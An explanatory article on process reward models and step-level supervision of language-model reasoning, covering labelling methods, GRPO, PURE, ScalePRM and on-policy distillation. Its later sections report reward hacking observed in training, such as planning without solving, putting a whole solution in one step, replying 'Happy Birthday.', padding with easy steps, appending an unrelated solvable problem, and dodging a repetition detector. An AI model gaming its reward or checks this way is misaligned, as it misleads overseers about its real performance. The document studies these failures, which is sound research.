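# Step-Level Supervision of Language Model Reasoning in Training and During Generation

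## Steps, scores, teachers and the two places to use them

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On problems that take several inferences, developers usually have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Step-level supervision means judging each piece of that reasoning, while the simplest method is to check only the final answer. The judge can be a model that scores each piece, or a stronger model that shows what it would have written in the same place.

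Developers can use such judgements in two ways. They can train the model on them, which changes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and so affects all its later answers. Or, in guided decoding, a program can use the judgements to choose what comes next while the model is writing, without changing any weights. Most of the experiments are in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

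A step is a segment of reasoning treated as one unit, usually a paragraph or one turn of tool use. A prefix is the problem together with the steps written so far. The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over the next token or step, given a prefix. A rollout is one complete solution sampled from the policy.

### A worked example

A school buys 5 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 3 pencils to each of 25 pupils, and divides the rest equally among 5 classrooms. How many pencils does each classroom get? The right answer is 9. Suppose a model writes the four steps below. The numbers in the last two columns are invented for illustration.

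| Step | Text | Score from a process reward model | Teacher's probability for the step's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 24 = 120 pencils in all | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 25 × 3 = 75 pencils for the pupils | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 120 − 75 = 55 pencils left | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 55 ÷ 5 = 11 pencils per classroom | 0.04 | 0.85 |

An outcome reward is a single score for a finished solution, usually based on whether the final answer is correct. Here it is 0, as it would be for a solution that went wrong in its first line, so we can't tell from the score where the error is.

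A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. The drop from 0.97 to 0.05 locates the error at step 3. Step 4 is an odd case because it follows that error but correctly divides 55 by 5 to get 11. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) handles such cases by defining correctness for prefixes rather than isolated steps, because later steps inherit an error and whether they are correct in themselves has no clear answer. Many labelling schemes stop at the first mistake.

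A teacher is a stronger model that reads the same prefix. It assigns its own probabilities to what should follow steps 1 and 2, and nearly all of the probability falls on 45, so it supplies the correction for step 3, which a score alone does not. At step 4 its probability for 11 is high again because 11 does follow from 55, though some teachers would go back and redo the subtraction. In on-policy distillation, developers train a student model to match a teacher at prefixes the student produced. They usually measure the mismatch by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

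### Two meanings of a step score

A score of 0.05 on step 3 can mean either that the step is probably false or that a solution which begins this way will probably end in a wrong answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve the name PRM for a model that judges whether a step is correct, and use "value model" for one that forecasts whether the final answer will be correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the literature sometimes uses PRM for the second kind too.

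The value of a prefix is the probability that a given policy, continuing from the prefix, reaches a correct answer, so it depends on the policy. Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the model begins by writing that 1 + 2 = 3 and that it will continue in order. A grader that checks correctness should pass this step. But 98 additions remain, and for a small model that gets 2% of its additions wrong, the prefix has a value of 0.98⁹⁸, or about 0.14. For a model that gets one in 10,000 additions wrong, the same prefix has a value of 0.99.

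The two meanings can also differ when a step is false but the model still reaches the correct answer. Step 3 of the pencil solution is false, but a model that habitually rechecks its work may return to it, find 45 and finish with 9. If three of eight continuations do this, the step's estimated value is 0.375, which is an odd score for a false statement.

Graders need instructions on whether to accept a step that takes a logical approach but leads in the wrong direction. The rubric of *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects besides mathematics, accepts such steps. Other scores measure progress, which is the change in value from one step to the next.

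### How researchers obtain step labels

A PRM is a trained model, so people or an automated method must label the steps it learns from. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind used human annotators in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which studied GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if its content was incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution, so the definition of correctness partly included a step's value. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and the mistake and all later steps were labeled incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

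For comparison, Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model (ORM) that also scored every step, but learned from whether the solution's final answer was right. Its score therefore estimates value rather than the correctness of the step. On GSM8K this distinction mattered little. The ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels of the kind it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of problem.

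On hard problems, a correct final answer is poor evidence of correct reasoning. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a test set in which people marked the first error in solutions to problems of increasing difficulty. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those for GSM8K contain a faulty step, compared with 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of very hard problems.

Training on answers alone can leave such faults in place. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on whether its answers were right with one trained to imitate worked human solutions. Their final-answer error rates were nearly the same, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% from the answer-trained model had a reasoning error, against 11.4% from the model trained on human solutions. In one such case, the answer-trained model solved a problem about face masks correctly but stated that there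 are 2 days in a day. The annotators disagreed often enough that the ranges around the two reasoning-error rates overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, increased the scale of human labelling about a hundredfold. The problems came from MATH, which is harder than GSM8K, and the solutions from a version of GPT-4. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each hour of labelling, the team mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, where a large PRM replaced the labellers, this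 selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling at random.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, removed the people. Take a prefix that ends in the step to be labelled, have a language model finish the solution several times, and check each final answer. If $N$ continuations give answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and the right answer is $a^*$, the soft label is the share that succeed:

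$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the pencil example, three of the eight continuations from step 3 succeed, so the step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1, which marks it as good even though it is false.

The hard label has a built-in weakness, because sampling more continuations makes a wrong step more likely to be labelled positive. If one continuation succeeds with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is $1-(1-r)^N$. A step from which the model recovers only one time in ten gets a positive label 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they checked hard labels against 160 steps they had labelled by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less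 accurate with more.

Sampling also takes computation. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations. OmegaPRM, a later method described in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), looks for the first error by binary search. It tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error. Ten steps require at most four tests, or 32 continuations.

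It is cheaper still to have a large language model judge the steps directly. Gadetsky and colleagues go further and use neither human labels nor known answers. They insert plus and minus signs after the steps of several solutions, take the probability a language model assigns to each sign, and train a PRM towards the error positions that are most plausible overall according to the model's probabilities.

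To compare sources of labels, Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, trained PRMs from the same kind of 7-billion-weight base model on different labels. They tested the PRMs on *ProcessBench*, where the score (F1) combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. They also tested how well the PRMs chose the best of eight finished solutions, averaging the results over seven benchmarks.

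| Source of labels | Labelled solutions or samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best of eight (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled continuations (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, and they used the least data. For picking solutions with correct answers, the differences were small, and the Qwen team's sampled labels did slightly better. This is roughly what we would expect from the two meanings, since labels made from final answers are good at predicting final answers. To address this, the team kept only solutions where the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it located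 errors about as well as one trained on the full set of judge labels. Real step labels are still needed. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a Qwen PRM with large-scale process supervision still has the strongest overall result at locating errors.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-N means sampling N complete solutions and returning the one with the highest score. A PRM gives several scores per solution, which must be reduced to one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them to get the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues took the lowest. Neither rule is ideal for a PRM trained on sampled continuations, because each score is already a forecast for the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked better for such PRMs.

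The best-known result in this literature comes from best-of-N selection. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions for each of 500 held-out MATH problems. Selecting solutions with their PRM solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. The PRM's lead widened as N grew. Because the two reward models had been trained on quite different data, the team also ran smaller experiments that varied only the form of supervision, and step-level supervision performed better in those too.

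This 2023 result is now mainly of historical interest, and people often cite it for more than it tested. The team kept the solver fixed, explicitly leaving reinforcement learning on it to later work, and did not use the PRM to steer solutions as they were being written. The experiment showed that step labels make a better judge of finished solutions. It did not test whether training a model against that judge improves the model, or whether the judge is useful halfway through a solution. Even the finding about selection does not carry over automatically. When Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on the same human labels and used it to choose among eight solutions from a newer Qwen model, it averaged 64.9%, below the 66.2% of a plain majority vote. Their own final PRM of the same size reached 67.6%.

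### The policy-gradient update

Training on scores usually means reinforcement learning by policy gradient. The idea is to sample some rollouts, see which did better than expected, and adjust the weights so that the tokens in those rollouts become more likely and the tokens in the others less so. In symbols, for rollout $i$ out of a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t} A_{i}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}),\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

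Here $x$ is the problem, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$. Rollout $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, and the rewards of the whole group have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage $A_i$ is how much better an action is than a baseline. Its sign and magnitude set the direction and size of the update.

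The right-hand formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The baseline is the average reward of all attempts at the same problem, including this one. The earlier standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline, which takes a lot of memory. In November 2026, *G3PO* (2026) described GRPO as often seen as PPO's successor in popularity. The formula omits two of GRPO's restraints. GRPO also caps the gain from moving a token's probability too far in one update, and it penalises KL divergence from a reference copy of the model.

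Suppose we sample four rollouts for the pencil problem and only one reaches the correct answer, 9. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The successful rollout has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failed rollout has about −0.58. With an outcome reward, every token of the faulty solution in the table gets −0.58, including the tokens in steps 1 and 2, which are correct.

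Step scores are meant to fix this. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a PRM scores every step of every rollout, the algorithm normalises all the scores together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If the four pencil steps have normalised scores of +0.6, +0.6, −1.4 and −1.4, their advantages are −1.6, −2.2, −2.8 and −1.4. Step 3 takes the heaviest penalty, as it should, but steps 1 and 2 are also penalised because they came before a mistake. In the paper's comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights, step-scored GRPO did better than outcome-scored GRPO.

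Plain GRPO already contains some step-level credit. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove this for a common variant that weights all tokens equally and makes one update per batch. Suppose a group has two rollouts that share steps 1 and 2 word for word, then one writes 45 and the other 55. Their advantages are +1 and −1. The two updates cancel exactly on the shared tokens, so only the tokens after the fork contribute to the update. In general, a shared prefix gets the average reward of the rollouts that pass through it, which is the same estimate of value that Math-Shepherd uses. The effect depends on rollouts sharing their openings.

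### One signal, two uses

Step 3 received a score of 0.05. When that score is used in training, the solution is already finished and stays wrong. The score enters the update as a negative advantage and makes "55" less likely after this prefix. Because the model uses the same weights for all prefixes, the update also changes its behaviour on other subtractions, for better or worse. The PRM is no longer needed after training. An update from a teacher is more specific because it raises the probability of "45".

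In guided decoding, the program uses the score before the model writes step 4. It samples, say, four versions of step 3, has the PRM score them, and keeps a version that gets 45. The final answer is then 9. The model's weights don't change, so it is as likely as before to write 55 next time, and the PRM will be needed again to catch the error. Beam search is a broader form of this method that extends several prefixes in parallel and keeps only the highest-scoring ones after each step. If every candidate gets 55, selection cannot help, whereas a teacher could write the step itself.

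Wang and colleagues used one PRM both to train a solver, the small open model Mistral-7B, and to select among its answers. With one answer per problem, the solver's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 31.3% after PPO with an outcome reward model and to 33.0% after PPO with the PRM. They also sampled 256 solutions per problem on a 500-problem subset. Before PPO, PRM selection gave 37.3% accuracy and majority voting gave 35.1%. After PPO with the PRM, majority voting did better, with 42.3% against 41.1% for PRM selection. They think the PRM was no longer good enough to select among the answers of the stronger model it had helped train.

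Uesato and colleagues had combined the two uses more closely a year earlier. In one of their methods, the model proposed 96 candidates for each step, the PRM picked one, and the model then trained on the resulting solutions. They also tried picking step by step at test time, without training. This gave a final-answer error one to two percentage points higher than choosing among finished solutions.

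Optimizing for the scores of a process reward model (PRM) can be unstable because the PRM is imperfect. It can lead to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic flaws in the PRM. Sullivan and Koller cite this problem and the cost of labels as reasons why learned PRMs have seen limited use in reinforcement learning. Search also optimizes for PRM scores, though it leaves the policy unchanged.

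Methods differ in how much control they give. A training update affects every later answer, and nobody chooses exactly what else it changes. A selection rule used during generation acts on one step of one answer at a time, and an operator can inspect it, adjust it or switch it off. Methods also differ in how many labels and training runs they need, and guided decoding needs extra candidates and scoring calls for every new problem.

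## Reinforcement learning on step scores in the PURE experiments

By early 2025, process reward models (PRMs) had a good record at choosing among finished solutions, and training a model on their scores seemed a natural next use. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this while developing its reasoning model R1, but settled on rewards for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and explains why. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and accurate step labels are hard to get in large numbers. Training against a PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates training.

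The team criticized PRMs only for large-scale reinforcement learning, where it judged that they gave too little benefit for the computation they needed. It still found them good at ranking finished responses and useful in guided search. The discussion includes no measurements, and the team warned readers not to conclude that the approach cannot work.

Technical reports from 2026 show no common practice. Mellum 2, a model from the software company JetBrains, got all its reinforcement learning rewards from programs that check correctness. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this avoided the need for a trained reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes GRPO with reward models tailored to the success criteria of each domain, such as mathematics or coding. DeepSeek then merges the resulting specialists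 into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the specialists act as teachers and provide the detailed training signal.

The Chinese company MiniMax does reward individual steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that its agents may take thousands of actions in one rollout, too many for an outcome reward alone, so MiniMax adds a process reward at each action, alongside rewards for speed and performance. The process reward mostly concerns form. The model loses reward for mixing languages or badly formatting tool calls, and gains some for well-structured reasoning. These are easier to check than whether an inference is true, which a PRM for mathematics has to judge.

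In *Stop Summation* (April 2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues asked why PRMs that work in selection fail in training. They attributed the failure mostly to the arithmetic that turns step scores into advantages, and proposed a different rule called PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning).

### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

*DeepSeekMath* credits a step with its own score plus all later ones, which is the standard rule in reinforcement learning. If a solution has $n$ steps and the PRM gives step $i$ a score $r_i$, the return of step $t$ is

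$$G_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=t}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of distant steps unless $\gamma=1$, in which case every step has full weight. The advantage is this return minus a baseline.

Cheng and colleagues point out that people who use PRMs for selection often judge a solution by its lowest step score, on the view that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step. They want training to pursue the same goal. Let $w$ be the position of the lowest score. The min-form return is

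$$G_t^{\text{min}}=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

The worst step and all steps before it receive the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing, because they cannot change the minimum score.

A PRM whose scores can be negative might give the four steps of the pencil solution 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.2. The last column of the table shows a softened version of the min-form.

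| Step | Score | Sum-form return | Min-form return | Softened min-form ($T=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 120 pencils in all | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.7 | −0.14 |
| 2. 75 for the pupils | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.24 |
| 3. 55 left (wrong) | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.34 |
| 4. 11 per classroom | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Under the sum-form, the opening of a failed solution has a return of 1.2. Unless the competing solutions have an even higher baseline, the model becomes more likely to begin this way. That is harmless in itself, since 5 × 24 is 120, but the model can collect this reward without solving the problem. If it starts with three sentences of planning that score 0.9 each, the first return rises from 1.2 to 3.9 and the answer is still wrong. The minimum stays at −0.7 however much good text the model adds. The main argument for the min-form is that its returns stay within the range of the PRM's scores,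 while sums grow with the number of steps.

Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real rollout of nine steps, where the task is to rotate one complex number around another. The first three steps set up the problem and the other six solve it. The PRM gave four of the six solving steps negative scores. The sum-form returns were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the three opening steps and negative for all six solving steps, so the update taught the model to set up problems but not solve them. Under the softened min-form, all nine returns were negative, with the largest penalty on the first step that the PRM had marked as wrong. However, the model's final answer, 6 − 5i, is correct, so the PRM's low scores appear to be mistakes, and the min-form passes them on to every step.

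The min-form also has drawbacks. Steps 1 and 2 of the pencil solution are correct but get the same −0.7 as the mistake, much as they would if only the final answer were rewarded. A second error after the worst step gets no penalty, and if the model corrected its bad subtraction in step 4, the correction would get no reward. The rule suits a PRM that judges whether steps are correct, as PURE's does, better than one that predicts whether the final answer will be correct, because that prediction can recover after a bad step.

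To put the min-form into practice, Cheng and colleagues change the scores and leave the rest of the training code alone. They multiply each score by a softmax weight, a positive number that is largest for the lowest score:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

The weights add up to 1, and the temperature $T$ controls how sharply they concentrate on the worst step. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the others drop to zero, so the ordinary sum of the new scores equals the min-form return. The team used $T=0.1$, at which the returns for the pencil solution match the exact min-form returns to three decimal places. At $T=1$, the other steps keep some credit, as the last column of the table shows.

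The team compared three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B. The average score over five benchmarks was 45.6 for $T=0.1$ and 42.8 for both $T=0.01$ and $T=1$. The paper labels all three runs as using known answers as well as the PRM, but the $T=0.1$ scores on every benchmark are identical to those it reports elsewhere for the PRM alone. One of the labels is probably wrong, so the comparison is hard to rely on.

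### The training runs

Cheng and colleagues first trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, and it did well on the usual tests. It scored 57.5 on *ProcessBench*, one point above the best PRM in that benchmark's original comparison. When they used it to select one of 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, the selected solution was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for majority voting.

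They then trained three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models: a general one with 7 billion weights, and two specialised in mathematics with 7 billion and 1.5 billion. The training set had about 8,000 problems from the harder levels of MATH. One condition used only rewards from the PRM, without reference answers. Another used only an outcome reward. The mixed condition used the PRM throughout but also rewarded correct answers on about 800 of the problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the algorithm compared each solution with the other seven to compute its advantages.

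With sum-form returns, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. The mixed condition collapsed at the same point, even though it included known answers for a tenth of the problems. With min-form returns, both conditions remained stable for more than 200 steps and reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the training steps that the answers-only condition needed.

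This is strong evidence that the rule matters in PURE's setup, but *DeepSeekMath* used sums successfully. It normalises the scores first, which gives below-average steps a negative score and so reduces the reward for padding with mediocre steps.

Even with the min-form, training on the PRM alone eventually failed. At about step 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. This happened in every run that used only the PRM. The mixed condition did not have this problem, and its training curve looked about as steady as the answers-only curve.

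The table gives the results, with an average that leaves out AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | Reward | AMC23 | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None (before training) | 47.5 | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| | PRM only | 60.0 | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| | Answers only | 60.0 | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| | Mixed | 82.5 | 53.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (before training) | 52.5 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
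| | PRM only | 60.0 | 45.6 | 42.0 |
| | Answers only | 55.0 | 43.8 | 41.0 |
| | Mixed | 60.0 | 47.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None (before training) | 40.0 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| | PRM only | 50.0 | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| | Answers only | 55.0 | 40.6 | 37.0 |
| | Mixed | 55.0 | 43.3 | 40.4 |

The main result is the mixed condition's average score of 53.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five points above answers alone. Nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23, where the mixed model solved 33 problems and the other two solved 24 each. Without AMC23, the three conditions are within one point of each other. For each of the other two models, the mixed condition's AMC23 score only tied the better of the remaining two. The average of 49.3 reported for the PRM alone seems to be a mistake, because the five scores the paper prints for it average 48.3, the same as for answers alone.

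The results for the other two models support mixing more strongly. With AMC23 excluded, the mixed condition leads by at least 2.5 points on both. This is useful because the mixed condition needed answers to only a tenth of the problems, but the lead is smaller than in the headline result.

These are also the scores of the best checkpoint from each run. The team saved the weights every 50 steps, which gives ten checkpoints per run for the mathematics models and twenty for Qwen2.5-7B. Picking the best of many raises every condition's score somewhat through luck. It raises the PRM-only score most, because the final weights of those runs came after the hacking had set in. Someone training on a PRM alone would need to know when to stop, and they could not judge this from the PRM's reward because it was still rising. They would have to check some answers, which the PRM-only condition was supposed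 to make unnecessary.

### How the models raised their scores

Cheng and colleagues saw models game the PRM in three ways, one of which was to plan a solution without carrying it out. When asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms, a model wrote seven well-organised steps about which identities to apply but put no numbers into any of them. The PRM gave planning steps high scores because they contained nothing false, and the sum-form turned those scores into large advantages. The min-form removes most of this incentive.

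The model also learned to write the whole solution as a single step. The software splits a solution into steps at blank lines, and the model stopped producing them. This happened when the team subtracted a baseline at every step, equal to the average score per step in the other solutions. If that average is 0.1, a two-step solution has 0.2 subtracted from its first return and a ten-step solution has 1.0 subtracted, even if the two are equally good. The team fixed this by averaging the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum length allowed, so the number of steps no longer mattered.

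Finally, some models stopped doing mathematics and answered "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. PURE's PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point. A polite remark contains no error, and a solution may still follow it. Training on the PRM's scores alone led to this failure if it continued long enough. Also rewarding correct answers on a fraction of the problems prevented it, because these responses never contain the correct answer.

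That last case helps to explain why the same PRM can be good at selection and bad in training. A normal model asked to solve a MATH problem almost never replies "Happy Birthday.", even in 1,024 attempts, so the PRM's score for that reply hardly matters for selection. Training moves the model towards whatever the PRM overrates, including text the model would not have written before. Search over partial solutions can also exploit a PRM's errors, but only in text that the unchanged model is already likely to write.

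Known answers did not always prevent collapse. In a separate run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in the mixed condition with the PRM's scores doubled. Training was stable for 360 steps, even though wrong solutions tended to be longer and more repetitive than right ones. At step 361, some solutions that the answer checker accepted also began to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. They received full reward because the checker tested only the answer, and the PRM's training data contained nothing like them. Reward and accuracy had both crashed by step 365, within five updates of the weights.

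The team tried to fix this by withholding the reward from any solution that a repetition detector flagged. This did not help much, because the detector compared exact text and the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms.

PURE's experiments therefore support DeepSeek's complaint about reward hacking more than they refute it. A better rule delayed the hacking from step 25 to step 270, and using a small number of answers prevented the form of hacking seen at step 270. Neither change made the PRM more reliable. Cheng and colleagues recommend updating the PRM as the policy changes, and replacing PRMs that only output numbers with generative ones, which write out their judgements.

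### Counting steps in ScalePRM

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried generative PRMs in training. Their PRM reads the whole solution, judges each step in writing and ends with a verdict on the answer, so unlike PURE's PRM, it can detect when nothing follows a step. To get step labels without human labelers or known answers, they had a 32-billion-weight model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then trained a 14-billion-weight PRM on these labels and used it to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

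The simplest of their four reward rules used only the PRM's final verdict. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the model trained this way scored 47.4, compared with 43.9 for a model rewarded with known answers and 34.5 before training. This is a better result for PRMs than PURE's, but it doesn't support scoring steps separately, because every token in a solution got the same advantage and the step judgements mattered only through their effect on the verdict. Having the PRM write out its reasons seems to have helped most. A model trained with a PRM that judged each step without giving reasons scored 44.1, about the same as the model rewarded with known answers.

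When Rahman and colleagues put step judgements directly into the reward, the models began to manipulate the number of steps. One rule combined the verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0, with the share of steps that the PRM marked correct, $k$ out of $n$:

$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

A model can raise $k/n$, the share of correct steps, by making fewer mistakes or by adding easy steps, and this model added steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions spread over several lines. If one step is wrong in each version, $k/n$ rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only 0.01 to the reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. When all the solutions to a problem get the same verdict, their rewards differ only by such small amounts, and the division magnifies these differences.

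A different rule gave each step plus or minus $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of steps, so that long solutions would not earn more than short ones. The model learned to put the entire solution into one step, which then earned a full point. PURE's models had learned to do the same under a different formula.

The most successful rule kept an advantage only where the two judgements agreed, meaning on correct steps in better-than-average solutions and on wrong steps in worse-than-average ones. It averaged 44.0 on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1 for the verdict alone and 38 for known answers, so step judgements can improve results. But this rule also led to ever longer solutions unless the team penalised the number of steps, because the PRM missed most of the errors in long solutions, which left little to filter out.

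Having the PRM read the whole solution also created a new weakness. Before the team added strict format rules, models learned to follow a failed attempt with an unrelated problem they could solve. The PRM judged the second problem and gave a perfect score, while benchmark accuracy fell to nearly zero.

### Turning the step reward off

A developer can use step rewards early in training and then remove them, instead of repairing the PRM or the formula. In October 2026, Zhao, Cao and Hu tested this on agents that edit film trailers (*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*). Their policy was Qwen3.5-9B, and a step was one turn of the agent, typically a tool call. The tasks included choosing, ordering and trimming shots. The longest type, Fine Cut, required the agent to add sound and transitions and took more than 60 turns on average.

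One Gemini model scored each turn, and a different one judged finished work on the tasks that needed a judge. The advantage of turn $t$ in rollout $i$ was

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda\,A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ comes from the outcome of the whole rollout and $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares the score of the turn with the scores of other rollouts at the same turn. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the turn scores count. In one run it stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another it stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates, fell to zero over the next ten and remained there.

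| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per rollout | Rollouts cut off at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores at constant weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a constant weight, the agent learned to do more of what the judge scored highly, such as inspecting frames and reasoning at length, which was good editing practice up to a point. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before it delivered anything. Reducing the weight to zero prevented most of this decline, and the agent still inspected its material. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues report the final checkpoint of each run,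 so these scores include any decline caused by later updates.

The experiment also shows that summing scores is not the only cause of reward hacking. The agent learned to exploit this formula even though it rewards each turn without adding scores from later turns.

The benefit over plain outcome rewards came mostly from Fine Cut. On the three shorter task types, the two methods were nearly equal, averaging 0.568 and 0.559. Fine Cut may have benefited more because a single reward for the whole rollout loses more information when good and bad turns are mixed. The judge labelled 17% of turns good and 36% bad in the untrained model's Fine Cut rollouts, whereas good turns far outnumbered bad ones in the shorter tasks. But the validation set had only 26 Fine Cut tasks, all from six films, and their scores came entirely from a language model's judgement.

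Zhao and colleagues chose to reduce the weight over updates 20 to 30 after seeing the results of the constant-weight run. That interval is unlikely to suit other settings, because in PURE's runs the trouble began at step 25 with one formula and at step 270 with another, with the same model and PRM. A developer would need to track an outcome measure separate from the step scores and lower the weight when the two start to diverge.

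## Distilling a teacher into a student along the student's own reasoning

A teacher model can supply a training signal for every token of a solution, so developers don't need to train a process reward model. The simplest way to use a teacher is to have it write solutions and train the student to reproduce them. But then the student is trained only to continue text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher's solution to the pencil problem has 45 pencils left after the subtraction, the student learns to continue from 45 but not from 55. If it later writes 55 by mistake, it is more likely to make another mistake because it hasn't been trained to continue from that one.

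Errors of this kind can grow faster than the length of the task. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the problem to research on imitation learning by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in 2011. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps while it is in situations the expert has shown it. In the worst case, one mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation and it gets every later step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of mistakes grows as $\epsilon T^2$.

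In DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, the learner acts, and the expert then chooses an action for each situation the learner reached. This helps if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models, with the teacher as the expert.

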